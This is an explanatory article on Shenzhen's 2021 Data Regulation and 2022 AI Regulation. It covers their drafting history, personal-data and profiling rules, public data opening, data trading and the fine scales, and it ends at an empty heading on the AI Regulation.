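# The Shenzhen Special Economic Zone Data Regulation of 2021 and the city's AI policy

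## How Shenzhen came to write its own data law, 2020–2021

The Data Regulation of the Shenzhen Special Economic Zone (深圳经济特区数据条例) is a local law on data handling in Shenzhen, a city of more than 13 million people in southern China and the home of Huawei and Tencent. The Standing Committee of the Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress, the city's legislature, adopted it on 29 June 2021 and published it a week later. It took effect on 1 January 2022. Huld (2021), in *Shenzhen's New Data Regulations Explained*, called it the first such law from a local government in China.

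The Shenzhen Justice Bureau's *Regulations of Shenzhen Special Economic Zone On Data* (2023) is the official English translation of the regulation, which has 100 articles in seven chapters. Chapter one (Articles 1 to 8) sets out definitions, basic entitlements to data and the responsible departments. Chapter two (9 to 31) governs personal data, and chapter three (32 to 55) governs public data, meaning data that government bodies and providers of public services generate or process in their work. Chapter four (56 to 70) covers the "data factor market". The phrase comes from national policy, which since 2019 has counted data as a factor of production alongside land, labour, capital and technology. Chapter five (71 to 91) covers data security, chapter six (92 to 99) covers liability, and chapter seven is a single article giving the date the regulation took effect.

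The same legislature also passed the city's AI Regulation (深圳经济特区人工智能产业促进条例), in force since 1 November 2022, to promote the artificial intelligence industry. The AI Regulation relies on the Data Regulation for data. Lawmakers developed the two laws together, and Guo reported in *China's hi-tech hub Shenzhen looks at legislation for digital economy* that they were reviewing AI legislation in the same week that they adopted the Data Regulation.

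### The power to legislate and the 2020 mandate

An ordinary Chinese city may pass local regulations only where they do not contradict national law. Shenzhen can also pass special economic zone regulations, under powers delegated by the national legislature, because it is a special economic zone, one of the areas that China opened to market experiments from 1980. These regulations must follow the basic principles of national laws and administrative regulations, but they may adapt the details to local conditions. Article 1 of the Data Regulation invokes this power. One such detail is in Article 22, which lets people withdraw consent for some of their data while leaving it in place for the rest. Hogan Lovells' *Shenzhen finalizes the local data regulation* (2021) found this option in no other Chinese data law of the time.

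China's Legislation Law, which divides law-making between national and local bodies, limits what Shenzhen can legislate on. It reserves some subjects for national law, including the basic civil system, which covers who can own what and how that ownership binds other people. This limit became the project's main difficulty, because the national leadership had asked Shenzhen to work on property in data.

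In August 2019 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, called on Shenzhen to improve its arrangements for data property and privacy. A reform plan for 2020 to 2025 followed on 11 October 2020. Xinhua's *China unveils plan to pilot reforms in Shenzhen* (2020) reported that the city was expected to produce results by 2022 that other places could copy. Under the plan, Shenzhen was to be the first to improve the system of data property rights and to explore new ways of protecting and using them. The Shenzhen government's *《深圳经济特区知识产权保护条例（修订征求意见稿）》修改说明*, a later note on revising the city's intellectual property rules, quotes this passage. The plan also called for privacy protection, open government data and groundwork for a data trading market.

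It came with a list of 40 powers, the General Offices of the CPC Central Committee and the State Council's *深圳建设中国特色社会主义先行示范区综合改革试点首批授权事项清单*. Item 21 expanded the scope for zone legislation and let Shenzhen go first in artificial intelligence, driverless vehicles, big data, biomedicine, health care, information services and personal bankruptcy. Item 13 supported a regional big data centre and a study of whether to set up a data exchange or trade data on existing exchanges.

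The plan that gave Shenzhen this mandate came from the general offices of the Party and the State Council, although Garrigues' *China's Shenzhen City Enacted Regional Data Regulation* (2021) credits it to the National People's Congress, the national legislature. The difference matters legally because a policy document can encourage a city to use its zone power fully but cannot amend the Legislation Law. Shenzhen therefore had strong political backing to experiment with data property, but the legal limits on its power had not changed.

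### Three drafts in a year

The city's Justice Bureau had published a first draft for comment before the October plan, on 15 July 2020, and closed the consultation on 14 August, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. The draft required notice and consent for the processing of personal data, let users refuse recommendations based on their profiles, and forbade companies to use big data analysis to charge different people different prices (Digital Policy Alert, *Consultation opens on the Draft Data Regulations*). Most attention went to a new "data right" (数据权) for individuals and companies and, for public data, the state. Wang (2020), in *从深圳数据条例看大数据产业链*, an analysis for Xinhua's economic information service, welcomed it as progress on the industry's oldest problem, uncertainty over who data belongs to.

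According to Hogan Lovells, the municipal government issued a second version on 16 December 2020. It went to the Standing Committee on 28 December. (Hogan Lovells calls this the first draft, not counting the July consultation version.) The new version, now titled "Interim Regulation", kept the data right. According to DataGuidance's *Shenzhen*, the Standing Committee announced that people and organisations would be able to make their own decisions about data, control its processing and claim compensation for damage. The Standing Committee presented this as the first attempt to protect data rights in regional legislation.

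The December draft also allowed processing without consent for national security, the public interest and "the legitimate interests of enterprises". Companies could have interpreted that last exception very broadly. The adopted text contains only a narrow exception of this kind. Under Article 21, an employer may process employees' data within reasonable limits to manage staff or protect business secrets.

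The Standing Committee then revised the text heavily and published it on 31 May 2021, inviting comments until 15 June. The revision dropped "interim" from the title and replaced the data right with "data rights and interests" (数据权益).

According to Hogan Lovells, the revision also removed the draft's own penalties for illegal processing of personal data, including fines of 200 to 1,000 yuan for each person affected, to align the text with the national Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), which was still a draft. But it proposed fines of up to 50 million yuan for algorithmic price discrimination. A lawyer told Shen, in *China tech policy*, that no local legislature had attempted fines that large before.

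The May draft was strictest on children. It forbade apps to make personalised recommendations to anyone under 18, and The Star reported that it classed minors' data as sensitive and barred companies from using it to build user profiles. The text adopted a month later lowered the age to 14. Article 30 bans recommendations based on profiles only for children below that age, and makes an exception where the recommendation protects the child's legitimate interests and a guardian has expressly agreed. Article 20 likewise applies the rules on sensitive data only to children under 14.

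The change was most likely made to align with national law, as the PIPL also draws its line at 14 and the May revision had already followed the PIPL on penalties. It moved 14- to 17-year-olds from a ban that would have protected them automatically to the ordinary adult rule, under which users have to refuse. The lower age limit still challenged the business model of apps such as the short-video service Douyin, according to an analyst quoted in TechNode's *Shenzhen blazes trail for national data regulation* (2021), but the analyst doubted that a purely local rule would change much in practice.

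### What became of the data right

The July 2020 draft, as Wang describes it, and the adopted text differ as follows.

| Holder | July 2020 draft | Text adopted in June 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | A data right: to know of and decide on collection, refuse processing, see and copy the data, and have them corrected or deleted | "Personality rights and interests" in personal data (Article 3) |
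| Companies | A data right in data that they lawfully collected or generated themselves | "Property rights and interests" in data products and services that result from lawful processing (Article 4) |
| The state | A data right in public data, which the city government exercises on the state's behalf | No rule on ownership |

In its explanation of the May draft, the legislature said that people disagreed about what owning data means, which made it hard to write a new type of right into law, according to Seneca ESG's *Shenzhen Issues China's First Local Comprehensive Data Legislation for Consultation* (2021). In the explanatory document for the final text, Lin Zhengmao, deputy director of the Standing Committee's legislative affairs committee, conceded that a local regulation could not easily define data ownership. According to Huld, Lin relied instead on general agreement that personal data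 have the character of personality rights and that enterprises have property rights in data products that required a high level of intellectual labour.

The change of wording matters more in Chinese law than the English suggests. A right (权利) in the strict sense is an entitlement that a statute names and defines, such as ownership, and its holder can enforce it against everyone. "Rights and interests" (权益) is a broader term that also covers benefits that courts protect against wrongful interference, even though no statute has made them full rights. By choosing the broader term, the city could protect data without declaring a new kind of property.

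Individuals lost very little. Article 3 places personal data under personality rights, the civil rights that protect a person's name, reputation and privacy and that nobody can sell. This matches China's Civil Code, in force since January 2021, which already dealt with personal information in its book on personality rights. Nearly everything in the July list also survives in chapter two, though no longer under its original label, as separate rules on giving and withdrawing consent, correction, deletion and access.

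The final regulation gave companies narrower rights than the first draft had offered. Article 4 gives them a property interest in data products and services but does not mention raw data. A navigation company, for example, would have a property interest in the traffic forecast it sells, but Article 4 would give it none in the location records behind the forecast. Article 58 lets companies profit from such products and dispose of them, but bars them from endangering national security or the public interest, or harming the lawful rights of others.

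The adopted text does not specify who owns public data. TechNode quoted an analyst, Kendra Schaefer, who described the new category of public data as "owned by the state", but that was the position of the July 2020 draft.

The new wording of Article 3 meets the objection that a city cannot create basic civil rights, since national law already recognised the interest. Article 4 is less secure. Both articles grant their entitlements "as provided by laws, administrative regulations and these Regulations", which ties them to national law but also names the Data Regulation itself as a source. In 2021 there was hardly any national law on property in data, as the Civil Code merely refers the matter to other statutes. Shenzhen therefore recognised a property interest largely on its own authority, and stayed within its powers by keeping that interest modest and vague. Huld saw at once that companies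 might fight over who holds what, and that enforcement might be uneven.

A second objection concerned conflict with national law. Experts whom Huld cites pointed out that the Data Regulation treats "personal data" and "personal information" as the same thing, whereas national legislation separates the protection of personal information from the use of data. They expected this difference to cause problems for Shenzhen companies in lawsuits elsewhere in China. The adopted text kept its terms but defers to national law where a conflict would do the most harm. Article 92 leaves the punishment of unlawful personal data processing to the laws on personal information protection, Article 96 does the same for data security, and several other articles state that national law prevails where it provides otherwise.

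Legal scholars continued to debate whether data need a property right. In December 2022 the Central Committee and the State Council proposed to split data property into separate rights to hold data, to process and use them, and to market the resulting products. Zhang (2023) builds on this proposal in *产权结构性分置下的数据权利配置*, arguing that data property is a third class of right enforceable against everyone, alongside property in things and intellectual property. For personal data, Zhang argues that the individual should keep the personality interest and the processor who put in the labour should get the property interest. Articles 3 and 4 of the Shenzhen regulation make much the same division, in weaker language.

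Zhou (2023), in *数据确权的误区*, thinks that the search for a data right is a mistake. Zhou distinguishes a property rule, under which nobody may use a thing without the owner's prior consent, from a liability rule, under which a person who causes harm pays for it afterwards. In Zhou's view, data suit only a liability rule, and Chinese law already protects personal and company data more strongly than that, so a formal right would add nothing useful. It would also give several parties rights in the same data, and each could block the others, leaving the data unused. Economists call this an anticommons. If Zhou is right, Shenzhen gave up little when it dropped the data right, and may have spared its data market an obstacle.

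### Between two national laws

China passed its Data Security Law on 10 June 2021, 19 days before Shenzhen adopted the Data Regulation. The PIPL followed on 20 August and took effect on 1 November. The city's drafters therefore had the final text of one national law but only a draft of the other. When the legislature approved Article 92, the main statute that the article relies on for dealing with offenders had not yet been passed. The Regulation's starting date of 1 January 2022 solved this problem, because both national laws were in force by then.

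Articles 7 and 8 divide responsibility for supervision. Article 7 requires the city government to set up a municipal data working committee to handle major questions of data administration. The department for government services and data does the committee's daily work and, under Article 8, coordinates and supervises public data. The municipal cyberspace department, the local arm of China's internet regulator, coordinates oversight of personal data protection, network data security and cross-border data flows.

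Article 8 also names nine departments that supervise data within their own remits: public security (the police), market regulation, audit, national security, finance, industry and information technology, land planning and natural resources, economic development and reform, and employment and social security. Authorities in charge of particular industries supervise data in those industries. A company that wants to build a product from both customer records and city data can expect to deal with at least two regulators, the cyberspace department for the customer records and the government services and data department for the city data.

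## Personal data, profiling and automated decisions: the rules in force from 2022

Most of the Data Regulation's rules on personal data impose duties on the "data processor", the person or body that handles data and is responsible for it. (EU law calls this party the controller and uses "processor" for a contractor that handles data on the controller's behalf.) Personal data are data that reveal information about a specific, identifiable person. The final text of the National People's Congress' *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (PIPL, 2021) covers many of the same subjects. A company in Shenzhen must comply with both laws, so the differences matter in practice.

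### Necessity, notice and consent

Article 10 sets five requirements: a clear and lawful purpose, the minimum scope of data, notice and consent, accuracy, and security. The PIPL has similar principles, but Article 11 of the Data Regulation breaks the minimum-scope requirement into tests that an inspector could apply. The data must relate directly to the purpose, and the purpose must be impossible to achieve without them. The amount of data and the frequency of processing must be as low as the purpose allows. When the storage period ends, the processor must delete or anonymise the data, unless the law provides otherwise or the person agrees to longer storage. Staff may access only the data their work requires. A taxi app, for instance, needs a passenger's location during a ride, but it would fail the frequency test if it kept recording the location every minute after the passenger got out.

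Article 12 forbids processors to refuse people "core functions or services" because they withhold consent, unless the service needs the data. According to TechNode, many restaurants in 2021 required customers to give a name and contact details before ordering on a phone, and one of its reporters had to give a name, telephone number and gender to use a tap at a beach. Article 16 of the PIPL sets the same rule, with the same exception, but does not limit it to core functions. An app that withholds an optional feature from users who refuse consent may therefore comply with Article 12 and still break national law.

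Before processing, the processor must tell people who it is, what data it will process, why and how, how long it will keep the data, and what rights they have (Article 14). It must also describe the security risks and its measures against them, which the PIPL's list of required information does not include. In an emergency that threatens someone's safety or property, the processor can give notice afterwards (Article 15).

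Article 16 requires consent, confines processing to what the person agreed to, and requires new consent if the terms change. This limits the reuse of data for AI. For example, a retailer whose customers agreed to the use of their purchase records for product recommendations would need new consent to train a chatbot on the same records. Article 17 rules out consent obtained by misleading, deceiving or coercing people.

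Article 18 requires express consent to process sensitive personal data, meaning data whose leak or abuse could lead to discrimination or serious harm to a person's safety or property. The notice must prominently explain why the processing is necessary and how it could affect the person. Hogan Lovells noted that the PIPL, then still a draft, went further and required separate consent, meaning consent to that one use, not bundled with others. The adopted PIPL kept this requirement, so express consent under Article 18 is not enough by itself.

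### Biometric data

Article 19 sets stricter rules for biometric data, which include genes, fingerprints, voiceprints, irises and facial features. The processor needs express consent and must also offer an alternative that uses other data. An office building that opens its doors by face scan, for example, would also have to offer something like a card. The processor may omit the alternative only if the purpose requires biometric data and no other personal data can replace them. It needs express consent again before using the biometric data for another purpose.

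The same article required the city government to issue separate rules on managing biometric data. A web search in December 2026 found no such rules. National rules have since covered part of the subject. The Cyberspace Administration of China and Ministry of Public Security's *人脸识别技术应用安全管理办法* (2025), in force since 1 June 2025, allows facial recognition only when it has a specific purpose and is sufficiently necessary, and requires the method that least affects individuals. But it exempts the processing of facial data in China to develop facial recognition technology or train algorithms, so Article 19 and the PIPL remain the main constraints on a Shenzhen company that trains such a system. If the company collected the facial data at an office door, it needs new consent to use the data for training.

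### Exceptions to consent

Article 21 lists the cases in which a processor can do without consent:

- The person has made the data public, or someone else has lawfully done so, and the processing fits the purpose of that disclosure.
- A contract with the person requires the processing.
- An employer needs employees' data, within reasonable limits, to manage staff or protect business secrets.
- A public body needs the data to perform its duties or provide public services.
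- A news organisation needs the data for lawful reporting.
- A national law or administrative regulation provides another exception.

The exception for public data matters to anyone who collects training data from the web. If a company trains a language model on CVs that people posted online to find work, it would probably need their consent under the first item of Article 21, because they didn't disclose the CVs for that purpose. Article 13 of the PIPL is looser, since it allows "reasonable" processing of disclosed information in accordance with that law. The last item of Article 21 accepts every exception in national law, so a Shenzhen company can rely on the PIPL's test instead, and the city's stricter wording probably adds little protection.

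Article 21 of the Shenzhen regulation includes an exception for business secrets, but Article 13 of the PIPL does not mention them. Article 13 allows processing for staff management under lawful labour rules and collective contracts. It allows further exceptions only if they are in national laws or administrative regulations, and a city's regulation is neither. An employer that read staff emails to protect trade secrets and relied only on Article 21 would have to argue that Shenzhen's power to adapt the details of national law covers the exception.

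### Withdrawal, deletion and trained models

Article 22 allows partial as well as full withdrawal of consent, so a user might stop a shopping app from processing location data while still letting it use purchase history. Hogan Lovells reads the article as also letting people withdraw consent for single steps, such as passing data to others, while the company continues with the rest. Article 23 requires an easy way to withdraw consent and forbids unreasonable conditions on doing so.

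Withdrawing consent stops further processing, but to have the data erased, the person must also request deletion under Article 25. The processor must delete data without a request when the storage period has expired or the data have served their purpose, unless the law provides otherwise or the person agrees that it may keep them. People can also demand deletion if the processor broke the law or its agreement with them. Even then, the processor may keep evidence of notice and consent for as long as its legal duties or a dispute require. Other articles give people the right to have errors corrected (Article 24), to see and copy their data free of charge (Article 28), and to receive reasons if the processor rejects a request (Article 31).

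Neither Article 22 nor Article 25 has a rule for models already trained on the data. Deleting the original records does not change the numerical parameters that a model learned from them. A developer can argue that training completed before a person withdrew consent is unaffected, because Article 22 protects lawful processing that took place before the withdrawal. That argument is weaker if the model can reproduce the person's details, because running it might then count as continued processing. Article 15 of the PIPL has nearly the same wording on withdrawal and does not settle the question either.

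### Passing data to others

The rules on sharing depend on the difference between de-identification and anonymisation. De-identification removes identifiers so that nobody can recognise a person without additional data, while anonymisation irreversibly prevents identification. A hospital that replaces patients' names with codes and keeps the list of codes has de-identified its records, but they are still personal data because the list can be used to identify the patients. If the hospital releases only the yearly number of patients in each district, the figures will normally be anonymous and no longer subject to the rules on personal data.

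Article 26 requires processors to de-identify personal data before giving them to others. They must anonymise the data only where the law or an agreement with the person requires it. Article 27 waives de-identification if the person consents, the data are needed for a contract with the person, a public body requests them in writing to carry out its duties, or national law provides another exception. Within the company, Article 76 requires processors to de-identify or anonymise the data they collect and to store them apart from anything that could be used to re-identify people.

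Article 23 of the PIPL restricts the sharing of de-identified records, which Article 26 on its own might seem to allow freely. A company that provides personal information to another processor must tell people who will receive it, which data are involved and how they will be used. It must also obtain their separate consent, unless another of the PIPL's grounds for processing applies. These rules cover de-identified records because the PIPL exempts only anonymised information. An AI developer that wants to train on a hospital's patient records will therefore usually need either each patient's consent or anonymised data, which may be less useful.

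The AI Regulation repeats the city's rule for AI developers. Article 33 requires them to remove identifiers (去标志化) from personal data before providing the data to outsiders. *Regulations for the Promotion of the Artificial Intelligence Industry in Shenzhen* (2022), a translation from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses "anonymize" for this term, but the duty is the weaker one of de-identification, so the shared data remain personal data.

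### User profiling

The Data Regulation defines user profiling (the official translation says "user portrait") as automated processing of personal data to assess a person. Article 2 gives examples of what companies might assess: work performance, finances, health, preferences, reliability, behaviour and movements.

A company that profiles people to improve its products or services must explain what it uses the profile for and the main rules behind it (Article 29). Users can refuse the profiling itself or only the recommendations based on it, and the company must make refusal easy. This is an opt-out system, and companies do not need additional consent for profiling, as Hogan Lovells pointed out. Because the article covers only profiling meant to improve products or services, the right to refuse might not apply if an employer scored job applicants or a lender rated borrowers, though the general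 rules on notice and consent would.

For children under 14, Article 30 replaces the opt-out with a ban on recommendations based on profiles. A guardian can allow a recommendation only if it protects the child's interests. Hogan Lovells read the article as also banning profiling of these children, but in the Shenzhen Justice Bureau's translation, it bans only the recommendations. A company that profiles a child for another purpose still needs the guardian's express consent under Article 20. Identifying which users are children is a harder problem. Hogan Lovells noted that the regulation sets no method for checking age and that children often use someone else's account.

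### Automated decisions

The Data Regulation has no general article on automated decisions. Besides the profiling rules, it has a ban on treating similar customers differently (Article 69) and a provision on automatic approvals by public bodies (Article 53). The PIPL covers automated decisions in Article 24, and the AI Regulation added rules in November 2022.

| PIPL, Article 24 | Data Regulation | AI Regulation |
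|---|---|---|
| Automated decisions must be transparent and their results fair and impartial | Companies must disclose the use and main rules of a profile (Article 29); no general duty of fairness | Providers must explain certain algorithms to the public (Article 71); no discrimination by race, gender, nationality, ethnicity or religious belief (Article 72) |
| No unreasonable differences between individuals in prices or other terms | No use of data analysis to treat customers in the same position differently, with four exceptions (Article 69) | No algorithmic price discrimination that harms consumers (Article 72) |
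| Targeted information and marketing must come with an untargeted option or an easy way to refuse | Users can refuse the profile or the recommendations (Article 29) | No specific rule |
| People can demand an explanation of a decision that may significantly affect them, and can refuse one made only by automated means | No such right | No such individual right |

The Data Regulation gives people more control over targeted marketing than the PIPL does. Under the PIPL, a national law, users can turn off targeted content, but the company may still keep a profile of them. Article 29 of the Data Regulation also lets them refuse to be profiled.

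The largest gap concerns decisions with serious effects, such as refusing someone a loan or a permit. Article 53 encourages public bodies to approve applications "without human intervention" where comparing data is enough to decide them, but it does not entitle applicants to an explanation or to review by an official. The PIPL also binds state bodies, so applicants rejected by such a system could invoke Article 24 of that law if the decision significantly affected their interests.

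#### Price discrimination

Article 69 addresses a practice known in Chinese as 大数据杀熟, roughly "using big data to fleece regulars", in which a platform works out from loyal customers' data that they will pay more. It forbids companies to use data analysis to treat customers differently under the same trading conditions. Conditions are the same if the customers do not differ substantially in the security, cost, stages or duration of the transaction, or in their credit status. The exceptions cover:

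- terms that reflect customers' actual needs and follow legitimate trading practice
- promotions for new users within a reasonable period
- random offers under fair and non-discriminatory rules
- other cases provided for by laws and regulations.

This ban is wider than the PIPL's in one respect, since it also protects business customers. But the exception for new users allows some of the treatment that regular customers complain about. *从消费者权到个人信息保护* (Wen and Zhu, 2025) describes reports of a new practice during the annual "Double 11" sales, in which platforms kept regular customers out of promotions and stopped them from buying discounted goods. A company could try to defend this as a promotion for newcomers, and a court would then have to decide what counts as a reasonable period.

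Wen and Zhu argue that control over personal information works better than consumer law against price discrimination, because it can stop the practice before anyone sets a price. By that reasoning, Article 29's right to refuse profiling could protect a careful customer better than Article 69, which requires someone to discover and prove a difference in price even though most customers never see what others pay.

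Article 72 of the AI Regulation forbids the use of algorithms to harm consumers through price discrimination, fraud or other conduct based on their habits, preferences and ability to pay. It is simpler than Article 69 because it has no test of equal trading conditions and no list of exceptions, but it protects only consumers.

#### Explaining algorithms

Article 71 of the AI Regulation applies to algorithms used in public decision-making and in commercial fields that involve the public interest. Providers of AI products and services must explain these algorithms in a way that the public can easily understand. The PIPL's right to an explanation concerns a particular decision, and a person has to request the explanation. Article 71 requires no request, but it does not specify what an explanation must contain or when the provider must publish it. The AI Regulation also sets no penalty for breaching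 Article 71, because its punishment clause covers only the prohibitions in Article 72, and for those it refers to the Civil Code and national laws.

National rules already overlapped with this duty. According to Baker McKenzie's *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making*, services that use recommendation algorithms must explain them when the algorithms have a major impact on users' rights and interests. Since 1 October 2025, companies have also been able to follow a voluntary national standard on the security of automated decisions that use personal information, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *GB/T 45392-2025* (2025).

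### Penalties and the record of enforcement

Since Article 92 defers to national law, the PIPL sets the fines for unlawful processing of personal data. Under its Article 66, fines for serious violations can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover. Article 95 of the Data Regulation sets separate penalties for illegally taking or using competitors' data (Article 68) and for price discrimination (Article 69). The market regulator orders the company to correct its conduct and confiscates its illegal income. A company that refuses to comply faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan. In serious cases, the fine can reach 5% of the previous year's turnover, up to a maximum of 50 million yuan. This cap limits fines for companies with turnover above one billion yuan, so the largest platforms would pay much less than 5%.

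Article 95 does not make entirely clear whether a company can be fined for a serious violation that it has corrected. The Shenzhen government's *《深圳经济特区数据条例》行政处罚裁量权基准* (2026), the scale the market regulator uses to set fines, allows fines under Article 95 only when the company refuses to correct the violation.

| Conduct after the order to correct | Fine |
|---|---|
| First refusal, minor harm | 50,000 to 185,000 yuan |
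| Second refusal, minor harm | 185,000 to 365,000 yuan |
| Third or later refusal | 365,000 to 500,000 yuan |
| Refusal with serious social impact, obstruction of officials, or hiding or destroying evidence | Up to 5% of turnover, at most 50 million yuan |

A platform that had overcharged regular customers for years could therefore avoid any fine under Article 95 by stopping when the regulator ordered it to. It would lose only the illegal income, though national law might add other penalties.

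Under Article 98, qualified organisations can sue if unlawful processing harms the public interest. If none does, the procuratorate (the public prosecutor's office) can bring the case. Prosecutors can also press a regulator that fails to act, and then take it to court.

Web searches up to December 2026 found no court ruling, penalty or public-interest suit that cites the Data Regulation. The searches did not cover China's databases of court judgments, so there may be unreported cases.

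For personal data, this result is weak evidence of how strictly the authorities police Shenzhen companies, because Article 92 refers regulators to national law, and they would naturally cite the PIPL. Enforcement is active nationally. Prosecutors filed 4,086 public-interest cases over personal information in the first eleven months of 2025, according to China Daily's *China intensifies crackdown on misuse of personal data* (2026). In January 2026 the country's top prosecutors published six model cases, summarised in Huanqiu's *聚焦停车扫码、人脸识别* (2026). The cases came from Baoding, Chongqing, Guangzhou, Hangzhou, Shanghai and Jingdezhen, with none from Shenzhen. China Briefing's *China 2026 Personal Information Protection Enforcement* (2026) reported that a further national campaign was announced on 2 April, against unlawful data practices in apps, advertising, education, health care, transport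 and finance.

The lack of reported cases matters more for Articles 68 and 69, because they carry their own fines. National law also offers an alternative to these articles. CMS's *China's Supreme Court releases six Guiding Cases on data rights* describes the first set of model judgments on data rights, which the Supreme People's Court issued in August 2025 to guide lower courts. Mondaq's *A new breakthrough China releases its first guiding cases on data rights* explains that in one of these cases the court treated copying a platform's data without permission, conduct similar to that covered by Article 68, as unfair competition under national law. Sixth Tone's *China Targets the Algorithms That Made Loyal Shoppers Pay More* (2026) reported new national rules in January 2026 against using consumer data to charge different prices on e-commerce platforms.

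Wen and Zhu found that consumers very rarely win lawsuits over price discrimination even under national law, although the PIPL bans the practice directly. Article 95 may also have changed companies' pricing without any public record, because a company that complied when the regulator ordered a change would not have been fined.

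## Public data, data trading and the AI regulation of 2022

An AI developer in Shenzhen may also want data that its customers cannot supply, such as traffic counts, land records or hospital statistics. Much of this is public data, which comes from public service providers as well as government offices. Article 2 of the Data Regulation lists education, health care, social welfare, water, electricity, gas, environmental protection and public transport among these services. A metro operator's passenger counts are therefore public data, as are the planning department's maps.

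Public bodies pass public data to one another ("sharing") and release it to everyone else through the city's open data platform ("opening"). A private AI company normally has to rely on opening, unless it provides a public service itself.

### The catalogue and the city big data centre

Article 33 requires the city government to set up a city big data centre, made up of the data and the hardware and software for managing them. District governments may build branches under the city's plan. The department for government services and data brings public data together in the centre (Article 34) and plans the databases (Article 35). Basic databases cover subjects that many bodies need: population, companies and other legal persons, housing, natural resources and geography, electronic licences, and public credit. Authorities in charge of an industry build databases on their own subject, and each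 public body keeps one for its own work.

Article 36 adds a single citywide data catalogue. Public bodies must list their data in it under common rules, which identify where the data come from and who is responsible for them. The arrangements for sharing and opening data both rely on this catalogue, so outsiders will struggle to find or request a dataset that is missing from it.

The regulation also aims to improve the quality of public data. Article 37 bars public bodies from collecting data from people or companies that they can get through sharing, which should reduce the number of conflicting copies. Article 39 makes public bodies responsible for the accuracy, completeness and timeliness of their data, and requires a special committee on public data to evaluate their work regularly.

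### Sharing between public bodies

Public bodies share data with one another by default (Article 41). Any public body that needs data on the sharing list can get them through a platform in the big data centre (Article 42). Under Article 43, a body that wants data must state its legal basis, its purpose and how it will use them. The holder must respond within a specified time and help with technical problems. The recipient may not use the data for any purpose other than the one it stated. For example, if an education department obtained housing records to check applications for school places, it would have to apply again before using them to train a chatbot for parents. If the platform lacks the data, the city may buy them from outside and add them to the sharing list (Article 44).

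These rules give public bodies an advantage in building AI. *深圳发布15个政务领域人工智能应用场景 人机协同服务新形态将不断涌现* (樊, 2026) reports on a list of 15 government uses of AI that the city published in July 2026. In one, the traffic police fine-tune a large language model and connect it to a searchable store of documents to assess the safety risks of electric bicycles, their riders, companies and roads. If the police need another department's records, they can apply for them under Article 43. A private company building a similar tool could use only the public data that the city had opened.

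### Opening data to the public

Article 45 defines opening as the provision of machine-readable public data to society through the platform. Public bodies must open data "to the maximum extent permitted by laws and regulations" (Article 46), and free of charge unless national law provides otherwise (Article 47). Article 48 sorts public data into three classes:

- Anyone can use unconditionally open data without restriction.
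- Conditionally open data are available to everyone on equal terms, but only in a specified way.
- Non-open data involve national security, business secrets or personal privacy, or the law forbids their release for another reason.

The catalogue must state the access method, usage requirements and security measures for conditionally open data (Article 49). Article 50 requires the platform to offer downloads, programming interfaces that let software fetch data automatically, and a secure environment for working with the data. Such an environment typically lets a developer run code on the city's systems and take away the results but not the records. This could allow developers to train AI models on some data that the city would not offer for download.

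Shenzhen had an open data platform before it had the 2021 data regulation. In July 2019 the data department asked city departments and districts to draw up plans for opening data that year, according to 深圳市政府数据开放平台's *深圳市 2019 年政府数据开放计划* (2019). They were due to finish by 31 December. Futian, a central district, promised 30 datasets, including dog licences, permits for carrying construction waste and approvals for outdoor advertising. Such lists help people check what the government has licensed but are of little use for training an AI model.

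The Data Regulation made opening public data a legal duty, but it gave outsiders no good way to enforce it. It sets no time limit for releasing a dataset and no procedure by which a company can request one or appeal against its classification as non-open. Only public bodies have a right to a timely response, under Article 43. Under Article 93, a higher or otherwise competent department orders a body that breaks the rules to correct the breach. A company could complain to that department, but the Data Regulation gives the company no claim to the data. The meaning of "maximum extent" therefore depends mostly on how cautious officials are, and they have more to fear from opening a risky dataset than from keeping a harmless one closed.

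### Trading data products

Companies can also buy data from each other. Article 58 lets them profit from data products and services they create through lawful processing. Under Article 65, they can trade on a legally established platform or directly with each other. The platform must make transactions traceable and protect personal data, business secrets and data that the state classes as important (Article 66).

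Buyers often cannot judge a dataset without seeing it, and once they have seen it they may no longer need to pay for it. The regulation provides for outside assessment, which is voluntary for sellers. Article 62 allows sellers to have third parties assess and certify data quality, and Article 63 encourages valuers to develop price indicators based on how current and complete the data are, the period and sample they cover, and their potential for analysis.

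Article 67 bans the sale of products that contain certain data. The Shenzhen Justice Bureau's translation describes the first banned category as personal data "collected without obtaining proper consent". The Chinese wording in the market regulator's penalty scale is broader and covers personal data included in a product without lawful authorisation (未依法获得授权). Under that wording, a seller could break the ban even if its customers had agreed to the collection of their data, if they had not agreed to its sale. The seller could avoid this by anonymising the data, but not by only de-identifying them.

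The second category is public data that the city has not lawfully opened. A company that obtained closed records through a contact in a government office could not sell a product containing them. The article also covers anything else that laws and regulations bar from trade.

#### Fines under Article 94

The official translation of Article 94 misstates the fines for breaking these bans. It gives a flat fine of 50,000 yuan where "income" is below 10,000 yuan, and 200,000 to 1 million yuan where income is higher. The Chinese text, which the penalty scale quotes, bases the fine on the value of the transaction (交易金额) and sets the lower fine at 50,000 to 200,000 yuan. If a broker buys an unlawful dataset for 55,000 yuan and resells it for 60,000, a reader of the English text might count only the 5,000 yuan profit as income and expect a fine of 50,000. Under the Chinese text, the fine is at least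 200,000 yuan.

Since 1 February 2026 the market regulator has used the following scale, which is valid for three years. In every case the regulator also orders the company to correct its conduct and confiscates the illegal income.

| Value of the transaction | Circumstances | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2,000 yuan | First offence, promptly corrected, no social harm | 25,000 yuan |
| 2,000 to 5,000 yuan | Promptly corrected, no social harm | 50,000 to 95,000 yuan |
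| 5,000 to 8,000 yuan | Ordinary case | 95,000 to 155,000 yuan |
| 8,000 to 10,000 yuan | Serious case | 155,000 to 200,000 yuan |
| 10,000 to 50,000 yuan | Promptly corrected, no social harm | 200,000 to 440,000 yuan |
| 50,000 to 100,000 yuan | Ordinary case | 440,000 to 760,000 yuan |
| 100,000 yuan or more | Serious case | 760,000 to 1 million yuan |

A smaller sale can also fall in the top range if the offender repeats the offence within three years, causes serious social harm, obstructs officials or destroys evidence, although Article 94 itself caps the fine at 200,000 yuan for sales below 10,000 yuan.

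Article 94 is stricter than the rule on price discrimination, since a company can be fined even if it stops as soon as the regulator tells it to. But relative to the value of the sale, the fines are highest for small sellers. The fine for an unlawful sale worth 10,000 yuan is at least 20 times the sale's value, while the fine for one worth 50 million yuan is at most 2%. For large deals, the loss of the illegal income and any penalty under national law would matter far more than the fine.

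### What Articles 29 to 33 of the AI Regulation add

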